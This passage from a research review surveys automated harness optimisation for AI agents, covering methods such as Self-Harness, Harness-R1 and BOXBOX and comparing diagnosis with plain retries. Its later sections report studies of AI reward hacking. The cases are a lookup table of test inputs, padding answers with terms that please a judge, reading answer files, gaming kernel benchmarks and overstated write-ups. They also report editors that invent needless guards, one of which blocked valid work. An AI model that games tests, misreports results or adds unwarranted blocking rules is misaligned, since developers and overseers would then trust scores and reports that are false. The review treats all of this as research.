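The agent predicted about half of the improvements, but two-thirds of the improvements it predicted didn't happen. Lin and colleagues describe this as about five times better than chance. That is too favourable, because their random baseline appears to choose from all 89 tasks, including those that already pass every time and so can't improve. With success rates of 70% to 77%, at least 20 to 27 tasks must have had a failed run, and about six improved per round. Random guesses among the tasks with a failed run could have been right up to about a quarter of the time. The agent was right 33.7% of the time, which is still better, so its diagnoses contain some information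 about what an edit will fix.

The agent was much worse at predicting regressions, anticipating only five of the 45 that occurred over the nine rounds. The baseline figures imply about 52 improvements, so regressions were almost as common. Some changes in both directions must be due to chance, since each task had only two runs per round.

This difference makes sense given what the traces contain. A failed run includes evidence of what went wrong. A future regression affects a task that works now, so the trace of that task may look normal. To predict the regression, the agent would have to notice that the successful run depends on something the edit will change, which requires more knowledge of the rest of the program than explaining a failure does.

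Like a successful replay, a correct prediction doesn't prove the stated cause. Because the editor's recall for regressions is low, a developer can't rely on its list of tasks at risk and has to rerun the tasks that already work.

### Self-Harness: testing before accepting

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs those tests before adopting an edit. It also uses the same model to solve the tasks and write the edits. It groups failed runs that match in three respects: what the verifier rejected, what the agent did that led to the rejection, and how directly that behaviour caused the failure. Two runs that timed out can therefore fall into different groups and need different repairs.

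The model reads descriptions of these groups and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. The system tests every edit on two sets of tasks. The failures come from the first set, and the model never sees traces from the second. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of successes on the two sets, the system accepts an edit only if

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and max(Δ₁, Δ₂) > 0

It then merges the accepted edits and starts another round. The table shows success rates before and after on subsets of three benchmarks, with both sets of tasks combined.

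| Model | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 46.0% → 52.5% | 48.6% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 22.5% → 52.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 52.0% → 55.5% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

The system used the second set to choose edits and rejected any that lowered the score on it, so the final harnesses were likely to score higher on that set. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless call the set held out and stress that every final harness improved on it. A set not used to choose edits would have been a fairer test. The starting harness was also deliberately minimal, which left a lot of room for improvement. Still, gains as large as GLM-5's on AppWorld are unlikely to come from selection alone.

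The repairs differed across the three models. MiniMax's harness prompts it to create the required output file early and interrupts it after 50 tool messages. GLM-5's harness makes changes to its environment last from one shell command to the next. Qwen tended to abandon files after errors. In one run it wrote the required script, failed several times to edit it, deleted it and stopped. Its new harness responds to a tool error with a reminder to create whatever file is missing, and in the later run Qwen rebuilt the script and finished the task.

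It is less clear that small, tested edits beat a complete rewrite. Shah and Kathrotia compared the two on 40 new bug-fixing tasks. The rewrite solved 17 and the tested edits solved 16, although the abstract says the tested edits did better. With a stronger model, the rewrite solved 12 and the tested edits solved 15. The two differed more in token use. The rewrite let the agent work for 28 turns without shortening old tool results, and on the first model it used nearly ten times as many tokens per task as the tested edits. Testing also caught an edit that raised the turn limit from 12 to 18, which had improved results on the development tasks but lowered them on the validation tasks.

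### Harness-R1: training the editor

In Meta-Harness, AHE and Self-Harness, the editor's parameters stay the same whether its edits succeed or fail. *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the editor on the results of its patches. The solver and the editor both started as Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and training changed only the editor.

The editor reads a batch of failed runs and writes a patch that can run code at four points: before the task starts, before the model chooses an action, before the action takes effect, and after the result comes back. For example, an agent in the WebShop simulation bought a hairpiece without selecting the black-brown colour the customer wanted. The editor wrote a check that blocks a purchase if a required option is unselected or the price is over budget. On the next run, the agent again tried to buy too early, received the check's message,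 chose the colour and completed the task. In the batch of ten tasks, complete successes rose from two to five.

Training began with 877 patches by GPT-5.5 that had at least done no harm. The editor then practised by writing eight patches for each batch of failures. For a patch P and a batch of n tasks, the reward is the average change in the solver's score:

r = (1/n) × Σ (Rᵢᴾ − Rᵢ⁰)

Here Rᵢ⁰ is the score on task i before the patch and Rᵢᴾ is the score after it. The batch includes tasks that had already succeeded, so a patch loses reward for breaking them. A patch that doesn't run gets zero. Training makes the editor more likely to write patches like those that did better than the average of the eight.

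The solver's average success rate across WebShop, ALFWorld and a set of database tasks rose from 44.3% to 53.6%. It was 46.4% with an editor that had only imitated GPT-5.5's patches, and 47.9% with GPT-5.5 itself as the editor. In these tests, the editor had read failures from the same tasks used to score its patches.

Shao and colleagues also ran a stricter test. For each benchmark, they gave the editor ten failures, had it write one patch, and applied that patch to all the other tasks. Over three repetitions, success on these 1,270 tasks rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points. Two much larger models did worse as editors, with Qwen3.5-397B lowering the success rate by 4.3 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.4. Most of the difference probably comes from training, because only the small editor had learned from the effects of its patches.

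Harness-R1 is good evidence for one part of Ought's fourth condition, that models could learn to improve programs. It gives less direct evidence about diagnosis, because the reward depends only on whether the solver does better, so a patch earns the same reward even if the editor's explanation is wrong. Ought had hoped that people would supervise the steps of such work, but this editor learns from outcomes.

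### Raw traces or reports

Meta-Harness and AHE seem to give opposite advice about what an editing agent should read. Meta-Harness found that summaries were almost useless without the traces behind them. AHE requires its editing agent to read the Agent Debugger's reports first and tells it that it should rarely need the raw traces.

Only Lee and colleagues tested replacing traces with summaries. Lin and colleagues removed parts of the finished harness but never withheld the reports or the traces from the editor, so their results don't show which it needed. Their reports may also preserve more of the useful detail than the summaries in Meta-Harness did, because the Agent Debugger, which writes them, is an agent that explores the files and can compare a successful run of a task with a failed one.

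The Meta-Harness agent has millions of tokens available, so it too has to choose which files to read, but it can choose after a question comes up. A summary written in advance may leave out something that becomes important later. For example, the clean-up instruction in the Terminal-Bench search stood out only after two harnesses containing it had failed.

It therefore seems sensible to keep the traces and use the reports as a guide to them. Grouping failures, as Self-Harness does, also helps separate recurring faults from random slips. But if the system assigns the wrong cause, the grouping can hide the mistake, and the editor in Self-Harness has no raw logs to check it against.

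### Whether the model is fixing its own program

These systems differ in how far the solver is fixing its own program.

| System | Solver | Editor |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | GPT-OSS or Claude models | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| AHE | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with more reasoning |
| Self-Harness | MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B or GLM-5 | The same model as the solver |
| Harness-R1 | Qwen3.5-9B | A separately trained copy of Qwen3.5-9B |

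If a stronger model edits the harness, it may add its own knowledge for the weaker model to use. That can be an inexpensive way to improve a small model, but it doesn't show that the small model could have found the fault itself. The method also can't be used on the strongest model, since there is no stronger one to edit its harness.

Zhang and colleagues describe both Meta-Harness and AHE as cases of stronger agents helping weaker ones. That description fits the classification and maths experiments in Meta-Harness, but AHE used GPT-5.4 in every role. Harness-R1 is harder to categorize because its editor began with the same parameters as the solver and then learned from GPT-5.5.

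A model that edits its own harness may have the same blind spots as editor and as solver. The practice tasks provide some protection because their verifiers are external to the model and can reject a repair based on a misunderstanding. The editor may not need to be especially large. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which mid-sized models that followed instructions well proposed edits about as useful as those from the strongest models. They still recommend a stronger editor for small solvers and for agents that don't specialise in code. Harness-R1 suggests that training a small editor is another option.

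The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system covered in the review, comes closer to revising its own program. Its agent edits the same code it uses to perform tasks and make edits, so improving its editing tool can help with later changes.

Many of the edits in these experiments also do not change the task decomposition. For example, a list of installed software or a guard against deleting files helps the model carry out a plan without changing how it divides the work. Others do change it, such as the draft-and-check step in Meta-Harness, the separate routes for different maths problems, and the subagents that Self-Harness added for parts of a task.

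## Whether diagnosis beats more attempts

A system that diagnoses a failure, repairs the plan and runs it again also gets a second attempt, which can make a large difference by itself. In the comparison of shells and debuggers, which used 500 tasks, a second identical run solved 30 to 40 that the first had missed. Researchers therefore measure what diagnosis adds by comparing it with plain retrying on the same budget.

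Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared diagnosis with more attempts on short Python programs. A model wrote several programs and ran them against tests. For each program that failed, it explained the fault and wrote a corrected version. A model that writes n programs and r repairs of each produces n + nr programs in all, so the researchers compared it with the same model writing n + nr programs from scratch.

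On APPS, a collection of contest and interview problems, GPT-4's success rate when it wrote ten drafts and repaired each once was 1.05 times its rate when it wrote 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two drafts and made ten repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times its rate with 22 fresh programs. Starting from many drafts helped more than repairing the same draft many times. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of drafts is more likely to include one close enough to a right answer to fix.

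The weak point in self-repair was the model's explanation of what was wrong with its code. Sixteen people explained the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time with these explanations and 33.3% of the time with its own. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 that people wrote. When GPT-4 explained the faults for GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 also did better than it did by retrying or by using its own explanations. In 2023, repair was at best slightly better than retrying, and better diagnosis would have improved it.

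### Four ways to spend five attempts

In July 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked the same question about harness optimisation. They object that earlier studies, including those of Meta-Harness and AHE, did not compare the search with simple retries on the same budget. They tested four methods, each with five attempts per task:

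- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- **Sequential refinement** makes the attempts in turn, and the agent reads a summary of the last one before starting the next.
- **Harness evolution** uses each round of attempts to revise a single harness for all the tasks. The researchers used AHE for this, without the part that looks up harnesses from outside sources.
- **Harness scaling** revises the harness separately for each task after every attempt.

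The tasks were the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark that AHE had used. All four methods started with a harness whose only tool was a shell. The table shows average success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, reported pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
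| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

When the agent had no tests and had to judge its own work, harness evolution did slightly worse than leaving the harness alone. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, harness evolution gained 2.1 percentage points over a single attempt, while parallel sampling gained 14.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains from harness evolution come largely from making several attempts.

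### What the comparison measures

The 82.0% for parallel sampling is the share of tasks on which at least one of five attempts passed, because the tests pick out a successful attempt if there is one. The 69.7% for harness evolution is closer to what a user would get from one attempt with the chosen harness. If both methods get credit for any success in five attempts, parallel sampling's lead shrinks from 12.3 points to 3.0.

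A result in the last column also favours diagnosis. On average, 32.4% of single attempts failed. Parallel sampling recovered 44% of that shortfall, and sequential refinement recovered 60%. Refinement and harness scaling both did better than parallel sampling with all three models. Given ten attempts per task, Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once on 88.7% of tasks with parallel sampling, 93.1% with refinement and 94.4% with harness scaling. These differences amount to only a few tasks, but they are all in the same direction. If tests are available, an agent seems to do better by learning from its last attempt at a task than by starting afresh.

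This advantage may come partly from remembering facts about specific tasks. In one task, the agent had to recover a damaged database, but it opened the database before making a copy, which deleted a file the agent needed. The revised harness included an instruction to make the copy first, and every later attempt passed. The diagnosis was right, but the new rule is of little use on other tasks. The matched budget also excludes the cost of editing the harness, which the researchers consider small compared with the cost of an attempt.

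A harness revised for all tasks should help with new ones, so Wang and colleagues also ran AHE on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose the best harness and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% with both the original harness and the new one. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With two runs of 34 tasks per model, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of a few points. But the result agrees with AHE's own test on SWE-bench Verified, where the finished harness solved only two more tasks out of 500.

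### How many later tasks repay a search

Parallel sampling costs the same on every task, whereas a developer pays for a harness search once and can then reuse the result. Let S be the cost of the search, counted in task attempts, and let s be the number of attempts that the new harness saves on each later task. The search has paid for itself after

N = S / s

later tasks. In the held-out experiment, five rounds on 45 tasks come to 225 attempts. If each of the five harnesses also ran once on the 10 validation tasks, S is 275. This leaves out the cost of reading traces and editing, so the real figure is higher.

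| Assumption | Attempts saved per task | Later tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the new harness is as good as five with the old, and all five would have run | 4 | 69 |
| The same, but the user would have stopped at the first success | 0.9 to 1.3 | About 210 to 320 |
| The new harness gains 1.2 points, as with Opus 4.6 | About 1 | About 275 |
| The new harness gains nothing, as on average | 0 | No number is enough |

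The second row applies to a user who has tests. The old harness succeeds 67.6% of the time on the first attempt and 82.0% of the time within five, so a user who stops at the first success makes between 1.9 and 2.3 attempts on average. For the third row, four extra parallel attempts without tests added 4.8 points for Opus 4.6, an average of 1.2 points each. The new harness also added 1.2 points, so it was worth about one extra attempt per task. This estimate is uncertain, because the new harness's gain became a loss of 0.3 points after ten rounds of search.

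The first two rows are hypothetical, since AHE didn't produce a harness that good. They show how large a gain a search must produce to be worthwhile for a user with only a few dozen similar tasks.

### More reliable, or able to do more

Kim and colleagues (October 2026) looked at the gains from Meta-Harness over many more attempts. They used Claude Opus 5 to revise harnesses for several smaller models, then ran each test task 64 or 128 times. For comparison, they ran a larger model, or the same model with more reasoning, in the original harness. The table shows the results for LawBench, where the model reads a case description and names the criminal charges.

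| Model and harness | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original harness | 18.86% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, revised harness | 44.00% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, original harness | 27.95% | 60% |

With one attempt, the small model with the revised harness leads the large model by 16.05 points. The large model overtakes it at 11 attempts and is 4 points ahead at 64.

The small model's gain over its original harness also shrinks, from 25.14 points to 3, when a case counts as answered if any attempt succeeds. The original harness answered 53 of the 100 cases at least once. The revised harness answered 49 of these and 7 others. The 49 shared cases account for 21.02 of the 25.14 points, so most of the gain came from answering those cases more reliably. The revised harness gained seven cases and lost four, a difference that may be due to chance.

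More reliable success is still useful, because a user normally wants one right answer and may be unable to pick it out from 64. The original harness reached only 42.15% within eight attempts, so it would need at least nine, plus a verifier, to match the revised harness's success rate in a single attempt.

This gain is also large enough to offset the cost of a search. Meta-Harness tried at most 40 harnesses on 130 validation examples from three datasets, or at most 5,200 runs. If a run costs the same with either harness, saving eight attempts per case offsets those runs within 650 cases. Including the editor's own cost would raise that number. Unlike the first two rows of the table above, this estimate uses a gain measured on held-out cases.

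The pattern is less uniform when the model's actions bring in new information. A classifier has only the input it receives, but an agent can search or call an app and learn something that another attempt at the old plan would not have revealed. The *Blow Out* repair, for example, reached a page that the old program had missed 128 times. On the 63 hard tasks in AppWorld, the original harness solved 82.5% at least once in 128 attempts, while the revised harnesses solved 88.9% to 92.1%, or four to six more tasks.

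On hard HotpotQA questions, the revised harnesses solved at most one more question out of 41. After a new search that concentrated on hard questions, success per attempt rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the number of questions solved within 128 attempts didn't change. A larger model with the original harness solved two more.

### Reuse on new kinds of task

The harness that did so well on LawBench did worse than the original harness on three new classification datasets, trailing it by 6 to 11 points at 64 attempts. Kim and colleagues traced one cause to a rule in its code. When a task has at least 30 short labels, the harness uses a prompt that allows several labels at once. That prompt suits criminal cases, which can involve more than one charge, but the harness also used it for Banking77, where each customer message has exactly one label. When a customer needed a new card and mentioned living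 in the United States, the model gave both "order_physical_card" and "country_support", although only "country_support" was correct.

*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the harness to each task. During the search, the system saves a diagnosis of each run and assigns any failure to one of six parts of the harness, such as its tools or memory. For a new task, it retrieves similar successes and failures and uses them to adjust the harness before the run starts, without feedback from that task.

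On held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, MemoHarness scored 80.6% and the Codex harness 72.2%, both with GPT-5.3-Codex. The same harness improved the scores of six other models by 4 to 23 points. These results are more encouraging than AHE's, but the test set has only 18 tasks, so the lead over Codex is one and a half tasks. On six other benchmarks, the harness learned on Terminal-Bench improved three scores by 3 to 6 points and barely changed the other three. Huang and colleagues didn't give any baseline extra attempts or test separately how much the saved diagnoses contributed.

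MemoHarness was also cheaper, at $6.89 for the 18 tasks compared with $10.28 for Codex, even though it used 72% more input. The saving depends on caching, which lets a provider charge less for text it has recently processed. In this test, 94% of the input came from the cache. These prices don't include the cost of the search.

In *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification*, Seyoum and Mittur (2026) report a case in which revision mostly helped the agent finish. At NVIDIA, they had agents look for the causes of 12 failures in chip-design tests. Kimi K3 attempted each task five times with each harness.

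| Harness | Completed attempts | Correct attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 of 60 | 17 | 5 of 12 |
| First revised harness | 58 of 60 | 20 | 9 of 12 |
| Later revised harness | 60 of 60 | 21 | 10 of 12 |

The two revised harnesses completed 71% and 76% more attempts than the original, but produced only 18% and 24% more correct ones. The original was right in half of the attempts it completed, and the revised ones in about a third. The revised harnesses solved more of the tasks at least once, but the search had used these same tasks. The first revised harness failed all five attempts at a task that the original had solved every time. The later one solved that task in some attempts but stopped solving a different one.

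In another search by Seyoum and Mittur, the average score on four validation tasks rose from 0.375 to 0.725, but on a rerun with all 12 tasks, the new and old harnesses each solved two. They had a better result on a separate benchmark of chip-design code, where a revised harness passed 61 of 142 tasks and a reference harness passed 45. The agent could compile and simulate its design as it worked on that benchmark, so it got much more feedback than an agent that only names a cause. The study doesn't compare either result with retries on the same budget.

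### Repairing the harness during a long task

Wang and colleagues found that harness revision clearly won in one setting, a set of games called ARC-AGI-3. The games come without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it takes compared with people. Each agent played 25 games, with up to 2,000 actions per game.

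| What the agent could revise | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only its strategy | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its saved notes as well | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Notes, skills, tools and automatic rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Full revision raised the scores by about 80%. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match symbols but misread their size. When it could revise only its notes, it spent 1,320 actions trying combinations on the second level without solving it. When it could write tools, it wrote a program that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, allowing for rotation and reflection, and then solved the level in 32 actions.

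This test limits only actions in the game. Writing and running tools don't count toward the limit, and the agents ran their own tools an average of 132 and 197 times per game. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the limit was 12 hours, including time spent on revision. The average gain there was smaller, at 11%, and revision did slightly worse in three of the ten pairings of a model and a game. Both comparisons were with an agent that kept refining its play, so they don't show how several fresh starts would have done. The researchers also chose models that still had room to improve on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 has achieved perfect scores on all 25 games with the version that can revise its notes but not its tools.

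In November, *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested revision on practical work. Agents had four hours to make a real piece of software run faster without changing its results, and could submit versions for measurement along the way. The agent itself decides when to stop and revise its harness. The system then pauses the task, lets the agent read its trace and edit the code, and resumes from the same point. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 50 held-out tasks, with three runs of each.

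| Method | Speed compared with the original software | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed harness | 1.44 times | $23.22 |
| Harness evolved beforehand on other tasks | 1.28 times | $24.56 |
| Harness revised between attempts | 1.54 times | $12.98 |
| BOXBOX, revised during the task | 1.70 times | $16.43 |

In one BOXBOX run, an agent that was speeding up a compiler made a useful revision to how it measured gains. It had measured a gain of 9.4% from one change, but the gain almost vanished when it alternated runs of the old and new versions, so the gain had probably come from variation between batches of measurements. The agent built the alternating test into its harness and used it to reject several other changes that didn't help.

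The harness evolved beforehand did harm on some tasks. During training, the editor had seen agents submit changes without good evidence of a speedup, so it added a check that blocked such submissions. On one test task, the check searched the wrong folder for the agent's work. It blocked 473 submissions over almost four hours while the agent kept trying to repair evidence that the check never read.

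That search cost about $1,376. The harness it found cost $1.34 more per run than the fixed harness and produced slower software, so no amount of use would repay the search. If it had saved $6.79 per run, as BOXBOX did, it would have repaid the search after 203 runs. The search may have had too little to learn from, since its training runs lasted 45 minutes and the test runs lasted four hours. Tan and colleagues also didn't test splitting the four hours among shorter independent runs, which would be the closest equivalent of parallel sampling.

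*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from even less searching. The harness is prompt text that sets out the agents' roles, the order of steps and what the agents pass to one another. After each run, one model judges whether the result is better than the last, and another revises the text. On 30 machine-learning research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort at first lost to the same model at maximum effort, but won 20 of 30 comparisons after two revisions. With Opus 4.8, the revised harness also cost up to 60% less than the most expensive setting.

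However, the costs are per run, and two revisions require two earlier runs. If each of the three runs cost 40% as much as the expensive setting, the total would be 120%. The harness would save money only if it were reused on at least one more similar task. Language models also judged the final results, using the same criteria that had guided the revisions. Lee and colleagues accept that harness optimisation often does worse than retrying when the cost of the search is included, and argue that it is worthwhile only if that cost is small.

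### When diagnosis pays

Suppose an attempt has failed. Let p be the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed, d the chance of success after a diagnosis and repair, and c the cost of the diagnosis as a fraction of an attempt. As a rough rule, diagnosis is the better use of the budget if

d / (1 + c) > p

If diagnosis uses half the resources of an attempt and a fresh attempt has a 60% chance of success, the repaired attempt must succeed more than 90% of the time for diagnosis to be the better choice. If the fresh attempt has a 2% chance, the repaired attempt needs only a 3% chance to break even. Diagnosis is therefore more worthwhile for faults in the plan, which recur however often the agent retries, than for one-off slips.

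The value of d depends on the evidence. The agent can learn whether a repair worked from tests, speed measurements and game scores, and every clear win for revision in these experiments had such a signal, except those judged by language models. The value of c depends on reuse. A search takes hundreds or thousands of attempts, which is too many for one task, but the number per task can be small if many later tasks have the same fault. The LawBench cases were similar enough for this, but the Terminal-Bench tasks apparently were not.

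On a long task, a fresh attempt also throws away work. An agent that restarts three hours into a four-hour run loses those three hours, so even a long diagnosis may take less time and compute than starting again. On short tasks, it makes sense to retry a few times first. One of those attempts may succeed, and if they all fail at the same step, their traces will be more useful for diagnosis than a single trace.

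## Risks of letting the model diagnose and repair itself

A repair based on a wrong diagnosis does more damage when it stays in the harness. One such repair, a check that searched the wrong folder, blocked 473 submissions. The model can also raise its score without improving the program, or change the program in ways that people can't follow.

### Repairing a failure that never happened

Researchers who optimise harnesses usually measure whether an edit removed failures, but seldom check whether there was a failure to fix. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the correct response was to make no repair. A model read records of a simple board game and could add any of four parts to the harness of the agent playing it. One part repaired badly written moves, one added notes with no effect on play, one blocked moves off the board, and one blocked violations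 of a "special rule".

The special rule was about illegal castling, a move borrowed from chess. The program that generated the games couldn't produce illegal castling, so the guard had nothing to block unless the researchers inserted a violation by hand. Every record also stated whether the move was legal. Five models each did the exercise 12 times with each kind of record.

| Records shown to the model | Runs that added the special-rule guard |
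|---|---|
| Some illegal castling moves, inserted by hand | 60 of 60 |
| Legal moves with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Legal moves, with a square repeated in some games | 15 of 60 |

This game had no rule against repeating a square. But real board games have rules about repetition and occupied squares, and the models' explanations described the repeated moves as likely violations.

Wang and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. When they used three other patterns that resemble no familiar rule, such as moves along a fixed diagonal, the models never added the guard in 180 runs. The models also never added it in 60 runs after the researchers inserted a sentence saying the list of rules was complete. The count was again zero when the researchers used neutral wording for the records, which the original instructions had called "failing games".

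GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 invented failures, and two of the five models produced none. The 25% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often other models would invent failures. The instructions are more typical, since harness optimisers commonly describe the editing model's input as failures and instruct it to remove them.

In a second experiment, the models revised the harness over four rounds. The system kept any addition that didn't lower the score and never removed one. The needless guard was present in one of 60 runs after the first round and in 11 after the fourth, even though the instructions were now neutral and the prompt showed a perfect score. If the chance of adding the guard is q in every round, the chance of having it after k rounds is

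1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Wang and colleagues measured q, the chance per round, at 5%, which gives 19% after four rounds, close to the 11 in 60 they observed. The same formula gives 64% after 20 rounds, but that is probably too high, because the formula assumes a constant chance and seven of the 11 guards appeared in the second round and only one in the fourth.

A rule that accepted only changes that raised the score rejected the needless guard when a model proposed it alone. But in two of 60 runs on records that also contained real failures, the rule accepted the guard along with useful repairs. The best rule accepted an addition only if the model cited a failed game and a program confirmed that the addition would fix it. This rule accepted both useful repairs in all 60 runs and never accepted the guard.

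Requiring the optimiser to cite a failed case works only if failures are recorded correctly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt revision for reviewing contracts and code. An import error had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the scoring system counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then tried to fix the agent by deleting the tax rules from its prompt. Citing a failed case wouldn't have prevented this, because the error in the answer key had turned a correct answer into a recorded failure.

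Errors can also enter through the trace. Agents often fail to detect tool results that are wrong but look normal, so the editor may attribute the failure to a later step that worked properly.

A model can misjudge its successes too. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent models could invent a training method as good as one in a human-written paper the models had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. In a harness search, a model could base its next round of edits on an inflated report like this. This is another reason to keep the raw traces and measured scores beside any summary a model writes.

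### Raising the score without fixing the plan

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing the intended task better. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In June, METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness.

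To detect this, researchers can use tests that a model cannot pass honestly. ImpossibleBench, published in 2025 by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, changes the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions will fail these tests, so every pass is evidence that the model departed from the instructions.

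Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, instead keep the tasks solvable and hide some of the tests. Their 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating-system kernel. For a database, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping records separately. The hidden tests combine these features in one query, which the written specification also requires. The measure of reward hacking is

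Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

where each s is the share of tests passed.

Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test. Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower than on the visible ones, depending on the search strategy used with it. On tasks whose reference solutions had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. On those with more than 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. However, size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

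One agent that had to write a compiler produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs, which is plainly a way around the task. Other programs had features that worked separately but didn't share data properly. Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as reward hacking, but an agent that tried to build the whole system and lacked the skill would also leave a gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which fits both reward hacking and lack of skill. Either way, the developer sees passing tests but has a program that doesn't work.

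Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings they widened it. A repair loop that responds only to failed visible tests can keep adding small fixes for individual features without correcting the design that should connect them. That design flaw would be a fault in the decomposition that the visible tests would not reveal.

Written answers are harder to test with code, so many systems use a language model as the judge. In one of Wahi's systems, the judge compared an agent's explanation of a contract problem with a human reviewer's. The judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain terms, so the optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt to include a standard passage full of them in every explanation. The judge's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision at finding problems stayed the same.

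Another of Wahi's examples shows that reward hacking can happen without a model intending it. An optimiser was revising the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing usable ratings. The scoring program then gave every item a 3 by default. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as its best.

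In a third example, agents could read files containing earlier results and the expected answers. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without access to those files. Wahi discovered the problem because one case had a faulty answer key that no honest review would match. Wahi now plants such cases, called *canaries*, and audits any perfect score. A pass on ImpossibleBench is a similar warning sign.

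Wahi's account shows that these failures happen in working systems but not how often. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, all the models came from one family, and the data are not public.

### A self-revising agent that cheated less

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite trend in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. All four SpecBench authors also co-wrote this paper. Their system, AIDE², starts with a research agent that improves programs within a fixed budget. A second agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if the new version does better on a set of research tasks. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

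Srikanth and colleagues then tested three versions on a kind of task that hadn't influenced the search. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and could see only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the finished kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but kept less than half of that speedup in training, or crashed there.

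| Agent | Reward hacking | Approximate number of the 38 combinations tested |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 55% | 21 |
| Version from step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final version, from step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Agent developed by people over two years | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 21 to 12 is fairly good evidence of a change, though a lead of three over the human-built agent could easily be chance. As in SpecBench, the measure doesn't separate kernels that game the test from kernels that are badly made. A more careful agent would therefore get a lower rate even if it was just as willing to exploit the score.

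The studies also differ in which score decides what survives.

| Study | Score visible to the agent or its editor | What decided which version to keep | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecBench | Visible tests | Visible tests, in two of the three search strategies | Hidden tests that combine features |
| Wahi's contract explanations | The judge's grades | The judge's grades | Precision at finding problems |
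| AIDE² | Research agent: public task scores; editor: private grades as well | Private scores that the research agent never saw | Kernel speed in real training |

About a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² graded and rejected had beaten the current version on the public score. A loop that selected on that score would probably have adopted some of them, so selecting on a separate score plausibly reduced reward hacking. But Srikanth and colleagues didn't run a version that selected on the public score, so the experiment doesn't establish that the separation caused the reduction.

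The final agent's prompts might have lowered the rate without any change in the selection rule, because they tell the model that hidden data will determine its score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. The researchers don't know which of the seven rewrites mattered. Their result also doesn't contradict SpecBench, since the final agent still met the definition of reward hacking in about a third of the combinations.

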